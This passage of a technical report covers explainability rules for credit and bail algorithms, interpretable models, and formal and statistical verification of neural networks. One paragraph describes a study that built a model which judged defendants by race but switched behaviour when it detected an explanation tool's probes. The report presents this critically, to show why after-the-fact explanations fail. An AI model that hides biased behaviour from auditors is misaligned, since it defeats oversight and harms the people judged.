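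A neural network does not assign points to each factor. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) held that lenders cannot use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific reasons for their decisions. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation behind it still applies, so lenders have the same duty but less official advice on how to meet it.

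Protection against unequal errors has weakened more. The federal rules on credit discrimination stopped covering disparate impact on July 21, 2026. Disparate impact means a practice that harms one group more without any intent to discriminate. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that a lawsuit against the change will not be fully briefed until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that civil rights and community groups filed a second lawsuit in October. A learned model has no intentions, so if it refuses one group far more often because of a pattern nobody chose, applicants now have a much weaker claim under these rules.

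EU data protection law restricts decisions that are made solely by a machine and significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The restrictions can therefore apply to a credit bureau even when a bank employee makes the final decision.

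An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula alone would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

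An engineer can easily rerun a network with different data to find the smallest change that would reverse a credit refusal. But networks can react to small, meaningless differences, so the result might be a grocery bill three euros higher. That would be accurate, but it wouldn't give the customer a reason for the refusal.

### Bank rules and the AI Act

On April 17, 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) asks banks to examine a model's design, compare its predictions with real outcomes, monitor it in use, and have independent experts challenge the work. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models. Banks should normally validate a model before its first use, though an urgent business need can justify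 using it earlier under tighter controls.

The guidance is not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other kinds of AI. It is unclear whether the exclusion applies to a network like nuFormer, because its developers first trained it to predict the next piece of a transaction record, much as a language model predicts text, and then tuned it to predict missed payments. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the regulators also rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

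For this report, the larger gap is the guidance's definition of model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A default costs the bank money and soon appears in its records, while wrongly refusing an applicant costs it only a little profit that it never learns it lost. A bank can therefore manage its model risk well without looking at the harm to applicants.

The EU's AI Act does address harm to the people affected. It classifies as high-risk the systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that help judges research and apply the law. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight among the duties for high-risk systems. These duties are not yet in effect because an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. Leaseurope (2026), a leasing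 industry group, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. Credit scoring and court tools are usually stand-alone systems.

The same amendment gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Lenders need this because they can't calculate a false positive rate for each group without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Even with that data, they won't know which refused applicants would have repaid.

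### Do these decisions need interpretable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can read in full. Rudin gave the example of a set of rules learned from the Broward County data that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offenses, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

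Rudin mainly objected to training an opaque model and then explaining its decisions with a second, simpler one. If the simple model matched the opaque one in every case, it could replace it. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10 percent, and the person who receives one can't tell whether theirs is wrong. Rudin also denied that using a simple model instead usually reduces accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful features, many different models tend to do almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

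After-the-fact explanations can also mislead more seriously. LIME, a common method, makes many altered copies of a person's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The copies often don't resemble any real person's data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building a model that judged real defendants by race alone but switched to an irrelevant feature whenever it detected an altered copy. LIME then attributed the decisions to the irrelevant feature. SHAP, another widely used method, was harder to fool but still failed in many cases.

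That model was a deliberate fraud, but explanations can also go wrong without fraud. Suppose a network refuses people who have both high debt and irregular income. Changing either one would reverse the decision, so one explanation method may attribute the refusal to debt, another to income, and a third to both equally. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that popular methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. A lender could then pick whichever explanation sounds best. With a readable rule, the applicant could see that the refusal depended on both debt and income.

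Defenders of opaque models reply that human decisions are no better. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and were unanimous in only three about whether to imprison the offender. A judge may also come up with the stated reasons after deciding. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that following an algorithm's risk predictions in bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime.

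More consistent decisions aren't always better, however. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but in this it resembled law students, and few people would want law students as judges. Whether the model's accuracy makes it a better judge depends on how far judges should depart from the rules for a sympathetic defendant.

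The comparison with people also does little to weaken Rudin's claim, because a readable formula is as consistent as an opaque one. And human errors differ from person to person. If five lenders each independently make the mistake of refusing 10 percent of good applicants, only one good applicant in 100,000 will be refused by all five. If they all use the same model with the same error rate, one in ten will be.

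Rudin has the stronger case on sentencing and bail. The records are short, simple formulas have matched the commercial tool, and a false reason can do a defendant great harm. The case is less clear for credit. Nubank's results show that a network can extract something useful from raw transactions, but the bank compared it with boosted trees, not with the best readable model. A small gain in accuracy could mean fairer decisions for many customers, or only higher profits. A lender that wants to use such a network should have to show how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model, and test by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.

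## Proving properties of a network

The weights of a trained network are a complete mathematical description of what it computes, so in principle engineers can calculate where it will fail before it does. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Unlike a test, it covers inputs that nobody has tried, including rare ones that an enemy might search for. If engineers could do this for any network and any property, the argument's fourth premise, that no adequate model of deep networks exists, would be false.

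### How a verifier works

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes branch and bound, the standard verification method. An engineer states the property as a region of inputs and a requirement on the output, for example that no input in the region produces a certain answer. A program called the verifier then treats the network as a set of equations. The weighted sums are easy to handle, but the units that compute max(0, z) are harder because each either outputs zero or passes z on.

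The verifier first calculates outer bounds on the output for the whole input region. If these bounds meet the requirement, the property holds. If they don't, the verifier picks one unit, treats its two behaviors as separate cases, and calculates the bounds again for each. Every split turns more of the network into plain sums, which tightens the bounds. When no units are left to split, the verifier has either proved the property or found a counterexample, an input that violates it.

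Suppose a network with two neurons slows a car that drifts from the center of its lane. Its input x is the distance from the center in meters, negative to the left, and its output y is the reduction in speed in meters per second:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. The bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require the car to be a meter to the left and a meter to the right at the same time.

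The verifier therefore splits the first neuron into two cases. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y is again at most 1, which proves the property. If the engineer had set the limit at 0.8, the verifier would have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Over this range, max(0, x) is never more than (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) is never more than (1 − x)/2, so

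y ≤ (1 + x)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

These straight-line bounds track how each neuron depends on x, so the x terms then cancel out. The best current tools combine such bounds with splitting.

Splitting can be very slow, because a network with K such units has up to 2ᴷ cases. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that the complete problem is NP-complete, so its worst cases are thought to take exponential time. Computing bounds without splitting is fast but can fail to prove true properties. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes such methods as useful in practice, though they "can make stupid mistakes".

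### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each possible encounter and stored it in a table. Even a greatly reduced version of that table takes more than 2 gigabytes, too much for current aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the encounter, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice.

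In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One of them is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. A counterexample also helps a certifier, because it is an exact encounter in which the network breaks a rule, and engineers can use it to start describing a failure mode.

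The competition's main track had 3,373 such problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 percent of them. Its results on six sets of problems show where verification works:

| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules for encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after a tiny change to the picture | 123 | 0 | 77 |
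| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same sign after a small change | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifier with 200 categories | 3.6 million | Same label after a small change | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | Same label after chosen pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, and their properties allow each color value in the image to change by only one brightness level out of 255. The winning tool left more than a third of the transformer problems undecided, though the designers of the set had removed the easy ones. No tool proved any of the traffic sign properties, although the best of those classifiers classifies 96 percent of German signs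 correctly.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The results can't show whether this is an advance or a bug, because the designers had left out nearly every picture with a known counterexample. A program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets and finished tenth.

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition's main track gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner gave one, and another leading tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can make a proof invalid. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that declared 98 percent of a set of handwritten digits robust, although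 adversarial examples existed within the certified distance for nearly all of them. For now, anyone certifying a network has to trust both it and the verifier, but the competition's organizers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Safety Nets

If a network has few enough possible inputs, engineers can test them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS Xu, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran each network on every entry of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Wherever the network gave the wrong advice, they stored the right advice in a small extra table, the safety net. In use, the system checks the extra table first and runs the network only if the situation isn't in that table.

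The system for turns consists of 40 networks, each with

32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792

possible inputs, for the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft. The networks were right on 99.65 percent of them. The system for climbs has nine networks with about 4 million inputs each, and they were right on 97.77 percent. With the extra tables, both systems match the original table on every entry. The method works however poor the network is, since a worse network only needs a larger extra table.

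The guarantee holds only for the entries in the table. Real encounters fall between them, and the system rounds each one to the nearest entry. With 41 values for a full circle, neighboring directions are about 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change a direction by more than 4 degrees. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over whole regions between entries, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. Neither version shows that the original table gives good advice.

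The memory savings are also doubtful at this scale. Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets, which take 5 and 223 megabytes, with the 4 gigabytes that even the thinned ACAS Xu table would need. They acknowledge that their versions cover far fewer situations. A plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take less memory than the safety nets, about 2 megabytes for turns and 35 for climbs. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could shrink the larger safety net to about 20 megabytes.

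Each additional input multiplies the number of entries. By their estimate, one part of a full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries instead of 53,792. A computer can still check that many entries, but it can't check every possible picture, since even a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁴⁰⁰ versions, or about 10¹²⁰. Perception also has no lookup table to check against, because nobody has the right answers for all possible pictures.

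### Robustness by design

Engineers can design a network so that a property is easy to prove, rather than leaving the proof until after training. They do this by limiting how much the network's output can change when its input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves its list of output scores by more than L × d. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

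Suppose the top score leads the next by m. A movement of the scores by L × d reduces this lead most when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, L × d / √2. The lead then shrinks by √2 × L × d. The answer therefore can't change as long as

d < m / (√2 × L).

If m is 0.5 and L is 1, no change smaller than 0.35 can alter the answer. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of 0.35 spread evenly over these numbers alters each by about 0.006, less than two brightness levels out of 255.

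The network produces m whenever it runs, so this certificate takes almost no extra computation. Keeping L small is harder. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on L, but if each of 20 layers can double a change, the product is about a million and the certificate is useless. Engineers therefore force each layer to have a constant of at most 1 and train the network to produce large leads. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one picture. The ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 erased the lead. The constrained network had a guaranteed distance of 0.24.

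*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion weights, so size is no longer the main obstacle. But the attention layers in transformers, the design behind language models and many vision systems, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so engineers have to replace them with modified ones. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of older designs.

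Obtaining guarantees also reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained by a related method that makes them easier to verify. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proved that no change up to the stated size alters the answer.

| Test pictures | Largest change to each color value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
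|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained without regard to proof classify well over 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The first network in the table misclassifies one in six unaltered images, which is too many errors for even the least strict safety integrity level. More training data raises certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

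A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer can have one too, such as when a network confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a bush.

### Guarantees with probabilities

Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee for any network, including transformers. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and takes the majority answer. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most popular answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the guaranteed distance is

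(σ/2) × [z(p₁) − z(p₂)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Nobody knows p₁ exactly, because it comes from a finite number of votes. If all of 1,000 copies agree, the 3/n rule still allows 0.3 percent of dissent at 95 percent confidence. With σ at 0.25, the guaranteed distance is then about 0.69. A car that processes ten images a second would have to run its network 10,000 times a second to get it.

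Probabilistic verification estimates how often a network will break a rule when its inputs are noisy. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the possible inputs into boxes and try to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. They then add up the probabilities of the safe boxes and the unsafe boxes separately. If the safe boxes total 0.990 and the unsafe ones 0.004, the probability that the network is safe is between 0.990 and 0.996.

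This comes closer than a robustness proof to the failure rates that safety standards require. But the result depends on the method's assumption that the noise follows a bell curve. The method also examines only a bounded set of inputs, which in the paper's example has a probability of 99.999 percent, leaving one case in 100,000 unexamined. To support a target of one in a billion, engineers would need a much larger set and would have to know how likely very rare sensor errors are.

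### Properties nobody can write down

A verifier can prove only properties that an engineer can state formally, and nobody has a formal definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. "Combatant" is even harder to define, because it depends on facts that an image may not contain. The law protects a fighter who has surrendered but not one who is about to shoot, and the two may look the same in an image.

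Robustness proofs avoid the definition by starting from a picture that a person has labeled and showing that the network gives the same answer for all pictures very close to it. These regions are extremely small. In one set of problems in the competition, a robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter. A new photograph of a street will practically never be within two brightness levels, at every pixel, of a picture in the test set, so even proofs around every test picture would cover almost none of the pictures the car will take. The car could try to prove robustness around each new picture as it drives, but a proof would show only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

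One reply is to verify the controller and leave perception to other methods. A controller's inputs are a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so engineers can write precise rules for it. Some benchmarks in the competition cover every state a controller can be in, within stated limits. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a sister competition on closed-loop behavior, in which tools check how a controller and the machine it steers affect each other over time. For small controllers with a clear rule, the argument's fourth premise is already false, because engineers can work out from the weights whether and when the network can break the rule.

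Such a proof assumes that the controller receives correct inputs. A braking controller could be proven to brake for every pedestrian reported within 30 meters and still hit someone whom the perception network mistook for a bush. The proof also depends on a model of the machine. In the drone benchmark, that model is a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so the proof applies to the network's approximation of that motion rather than to the motion of the drone itself.

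Another reply is to verify how a network's outputs for different inputs relate to each other. Without defining creditworthiness, a lender can require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else is unchanged. The competition's new format for properties can express more rules of this kind, including comparisons between two networks. In one new set, the tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity rules for ACAS Xu networks, so these checks can reveal faults that no single output would show. But a network can satisfy such rules and still be useless. A credit model that gives everyone the same score never penalizes a higher income, and a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

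Researchers have also tried to replace pixels with quantities that they can specify. In one benchmark, one network draws a picture of the road from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the network being verified estimates that distance from the picture. Each property requires the estimate to be close to the original distance. The winning entry proved 8 of the 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one undecided. Each proof covers every picture that the drawing network can produce from the stated range of numbers. To extend a proof to real roads, engineers would have to show that the drawing network can produce everything the camera might see, but they have no formal description of what the camera might see.

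## Statistical guarantees and what they assume

A statistical guarantee puts an upper limit on how often a network will be wrong on new cases in use. It requires examples from the same source as those cases, but no formal description of what a camera might see. A generalization bound is a proved limit of this kind, calculated from the network's error on its training data.

Training error alone is a poor guide, because the training program picked the weights that made it low. If a million people each guess ten coin tosses, about a thousand will get all ten right, and none of them can predict the eleventh. A bound therefore has to allow for how many networks the training could have picked from. The simplest one holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

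true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

Here n is the number of training examples, N is the number of different networks the design allows, and δ is the accepted risk that the examples were unrepresentative by chance. For one fixed network, the chance that the training error is below the true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one of N networks is at most N × e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the second term.

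Consider a small network with 471,000 weights, trained on 55,000 pictures of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. If each weight takes 32 bits, the design allows about 2 to the power of 15 million networks, and ln N is about 10.4 million. The second term is then

√(10,400,000 / 110,000) ≈ 9.7,

so the true error is at most the training error plus 970 percentage points. No network can be wrong more than 100 percent of the time, so the bound is useless. Reducing the second term to one percentage point would take about 52 billion training pictures.

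Older theory often replaces ln N with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of networks can label in every possible way. This doesn't help much, because deep networks are extremely flexible. *Transgressing the boundaries* (Hartmann and Richter, 2023), a review of the mathematics of deep learning, describes experiments in which networks memorized randomly labeled training data. On the digit task, such a network would make no training errors but would be wrong on half of all new pictures. A bound that depends only on the training error and the family of networks must also hold for this network, so it can't fall below 50 percent.

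### PAC-Bayes and compression

Better bounds depend on which network the training found. In PAC-Bayes, the developer assigns a probability to every possible network before looking at the data. This distribution is the prior, P. After training, the developer picks a second distribution, Q, usually the trained weights plus some random noise, and draws a network from Q for each prediction. The average error of these networks then satisfies

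true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√n / δ)) / (2n)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. It replaces ln N, so the bound depends on how much the network learned from the data instead of how much it could have learned.

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method on the digit network described above. They got a KL of about 5,100, equivalent to 7,400 bits, whereas the weights take up 15 million bits. With a training error of 2.8 percent, the formula limits the true error to about 24 percent, and the sharper version they used limits it to 16 percent. The error on test pictures was 3.4 percent, so the sharper bound was almost five times too high, but it was one of the first for a deep network that was low enough to be informative.

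Compression bounds use the same idea. If a developer can encode the trained network in b bits, b × ln 2 can replace ln N. For a network that fits into 10,000 bits after training on 50,000 pictures, the second term of the bound is about 0.26. The bound applies to the compressed network, so the developer has to deploy that version.

In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues at New York University combined the two methods to prove that a network's error was at most about 58 percent on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 94 percent on ImageNet, which has 1,000. When they used part of the training data to choose the prior, the bounds fell to about 17 and 41 percent. Much of that improvement comes from treating the remaining data almost like a held-out test. Later work extended compression bounds to language models with billions of weights, but those bounds apply to how badly a model predicts the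 next piece of text, not how often it gives a harmful answer.

### Certifying the training

Another approach measures stability, which is how little the result of training depends on any single example. If replacing one example would barely change the network's performance on any case, the network can't have relied on memorizing that example, and it should do nearly as well on new cases as on those it was trained on.

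*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) uses formal verification to calculate stability. The program runs the training with a range of values for each weight instead of a single number. Each range is wide enough to contain every value the weight could have reached if up to k training examples had been different. The program then uses these ranges to calculate how much the loss on a given case could change. A last step extends the result from one training set to others from the same source. At the default setting and 95 percent confidence, this step multiplies the bound by about 3.9.

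The method needs no mathematical assumptions about the training procedure except that the loss is limited, which the program verifies. Its bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other rigorous ones. One approximate method in the comparison repeatedly produced values below the true gap, so its results were not bounds.

In their largest experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained only a small hate-speech classifier on top of each language model. Their bounds get looser as networks get deeper and training gets longer. The bounds also limit the average gap between training and true performance across all the training sets a developer might have collected. A certifier needs to know the gap for the one network that will enter service, and the paper's bound on that gap is considerably looser.

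Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, asks for generalization bounds, but its 2024 guidance on machine learning acknowledges that the values for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". In the meantime, EASA suggests using bounds from the testing phase. According to Christensen and colleagues, a proposed revision, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, distinguishes a bound calculated in advance from a check after training. They consider the advance bound not yet achievable for large networks. Their safety nets for collision avoidance would pass the later check, because testing every entry in the table leaves no unseen cases within it.

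### Held-out tests

In a held-out test, the developer tests one finished network on examples that played no part in choosing it. N is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, which leaves

true error ≤ test error + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)].

The digit network was wrong on 3.4 percent of 10,000 test pictures. From this result, a simple formula gives an upper limit of 4.6 percent on its true error at 95 percent confidence, compared with 16 percent from PAC-Bayes. An exact calculation gives 3.7 percent, because low error rates vary less between samples than the formula allows. The difference is greatest when a test produces no errors. With no errors on 10,000 pictures, the formula gives a limit of 1.2 percent, while the 3/n rule gives 0.03 percent.

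The limit is valid only if developers don't use the test to make choices. If they test 1,000 versions on the same pictures and keep the best, N is 1,000 and the margin grows from 1.2 to 2.2 points. If they also study the errors and redesign the network in response, nobody can easily count the versions they might have built. EASA warns that going back to training after a test may invalidate the test data and force the developer to collect a new set. It also has reservations about the cost of a large test set on top of the training data.

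All these bounds count as observation under the argument's second premise. Even those that use the weights only limit the average error, and don't identify which pictures the network will get wrong.

### "Bounding the Black Box"

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a certificate that requires no access to a network's weights. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a domain, meaning the kinds and sizes of disturbance that the network must withstand. The developer then uses a statistical tool to show that the network's failure probability is below that limit.

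The example is a network for emergency braking. The tool starts with pictures in which the network correctly detected a pedestrian and makes many copies of each, randomly altered to simulate glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. For every copy, it records the highest score the network gave to a wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause an error. It then averages the results over the pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

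On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the tool's estimates were within 1 percent of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes to compute, while the exact calculation took hours. Because the tool needs only the network's inputs and outputs, an outside body can repeat the test after every update.

The difficulties begin with very low failure rates, such as aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, which Levy and Perl use as an example. On a bell curve, a probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average, but a sample of 1,000 copies rarely includes one even four standard deviations above, so the curve beyond that point is extrapolated. Suppose one copy in a million, with the glare in exactly the wrong place, makes the network miss the pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it, so the estimated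 failure rate could be one in a billion when the true rate is a thousand times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

The sampling margin is an obstacle too. They calculate it with the same inequality as in the held-out formula. To bring the margin down to one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, the developer would need

ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

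pictures, which would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. The target is also a rate per hour, while the tool measures failures per altered picture.

The choice of pictures matters even more, because the tool starts only from those the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses 3 percent of pedestrians in undisturbed pictures could still pass, because the calculation leaves those pedestrians out. The certificate also doesn't cover attackers and becomes invalid if conditions move outside the domain. The braking example is a proof of concept and includes no measured failure rate.

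The first stage, in which an authority publishes an acceptable failure rate before the test, is still worth keeping because it gives everyone a standard to check against. Neither the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nor the EU's AI Act sets such a rate. When the acceptable rate is not very low, an ordinary test on held-out data that includes the network's mistakes could replace the tool.

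### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a system give a set of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right one. For example, a developer who wants at most 1 percent of the sets to miss the right answer might use 999 labeled cases that the network did not train on, called calibration cases. The method works even if the network's stated confidence is badly calibrated.

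1. The developer runs the network on all 999 cases and gives each a score, which is 1 minus the network's confidence in the right answer.
2. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 990th as the threshold. The general rule is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error target. Here that is 1,000 × 0.99.
3. For a new case, the system includes every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

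If the threshold is 0.93, the system's prediction set includes every answer with a confidence of at least 0.07. In a clear scene, the network might give 0.80 to "pedestrian", 0.15 to "cyclist" and 0.05 to "bush", so the set contains the pedestrian and the cyclist. In fog, the figures might be 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, so the set contains all three answers. The car can brake whenever the set includes a person.

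If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. At 990 of those ranks, the score doesn't exceed the threshold, so the set contains the right answer at least 99 percent of the time. This guarantee holds for any network, though a poor one produces larger sets.

Very low error targets again require a huge amount of data. A target of 1 percent takes at least 99 calibration cases, and a target of one in a billion takes at least 999,999,999. With fewer cases, only the set of all possible answers carries the guarantee.

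The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of 999 cases a developer might draw. One developer's set may happen to be easier than most. About one time in 20, the resulting threshold will miss more than 1.6 percent of new cases instead of 1 percent.

The average over different kinds of cases is more dangerous. Suppose a tenth of the cases are at night, and the sets contain the right answer 90 percent of the time at night and always by day. Overall coverage is

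0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99,

exactly as guaranteed, though the system misses one case in ten at night. If people pushing bicycles at night make up 1 percent of the cases, the system could miss every one of them and still keep the guarantee. The poorly covered tenth could also be the cases in which the set has only one answer, and those are the cases in which a system is most likely to act without asking anyone.

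A developer can set a separate threshold for each group, for example by using 999 night cases to set the threshold for night. That restores 99 percent coverage at night, but someone has to identify the group beforehand and collect enough examples of it. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee the same coverage for every possible kind of case only if its prediction sets are too large to be useful.

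### When future cases differ from past ones

Every guarantee described here assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples. Hartmann and Richter point out that this assumption and the focus on averages make learning theory a poor fit for rare events and attacks. How much of a guarantee still holds after a distribution shift depends on what people know about the shift.

If they know how the mix of conditions will change, they can recalculate. The network in the earlier rain example missed one pedestrian in 100,000 in dry weather and one in 1,000 in heavy rain, for an overall rate of 3 in 100,000 when 2 percent of encounters happened in heavy rain. In a city where the share is 10 percent, the rate would be

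0.9 / 100,000 + 0.1 / 1,000 ≈ 11 in 100,000.

This assumes that heavy rain affects the network in the same way in both cities.

In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to such shifts by giving more weight to calibration cases that will become more common. The cost can be high. Suppose 20 of the 999 cases were in heavy rain, and the system moves to a place where half of all cases are. Each rainy case must now count 25 times and each dry case about half. The proof has to allow for the possibility that the new case has the highest score of all. For a new rainy case, the probability of that is its share of the total weight:

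25 / (20 × 25 + 979 × 0.51 + 25) ≈ 2.4 percent.

That is more than the 1 percent the developer will accept, so the system has to include every possible answer whenever it rains heavily. The system needs more rainy examples to give useful answers in the rain. If the new place has snow and the old data contain none, no weighting of the old data helps.

Suppose instead that some future cases will be of a new kind, and nobody knows which. In the worst case, the network fails on all of them. If they make up 5 percent of cases, the guaranteed coverage falls from 99 percent to about 94, which may be tolerable for sorting mail. But if a developer has shown a failure rate below one in a billion, and one future case in a million is of a new kind, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about one in a million. Restoring the original limit would require showing that new kinds of cases are themselves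 rarer than one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, that takes three billion cases from the actual conditions of use, so checking the assumption is as hard as measuring the failure rate directly.

One method works under any distribution shift. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the error target in conformal prediction after every case. With a typical target of 1 percent and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the target to 0.01 percent, which makes the prediction sets much larger, and it takes 99 successes in a row to bring the target back. Over 10,000 cases, the system will miss at most 2 percent, even if an opponent chooses the cases.

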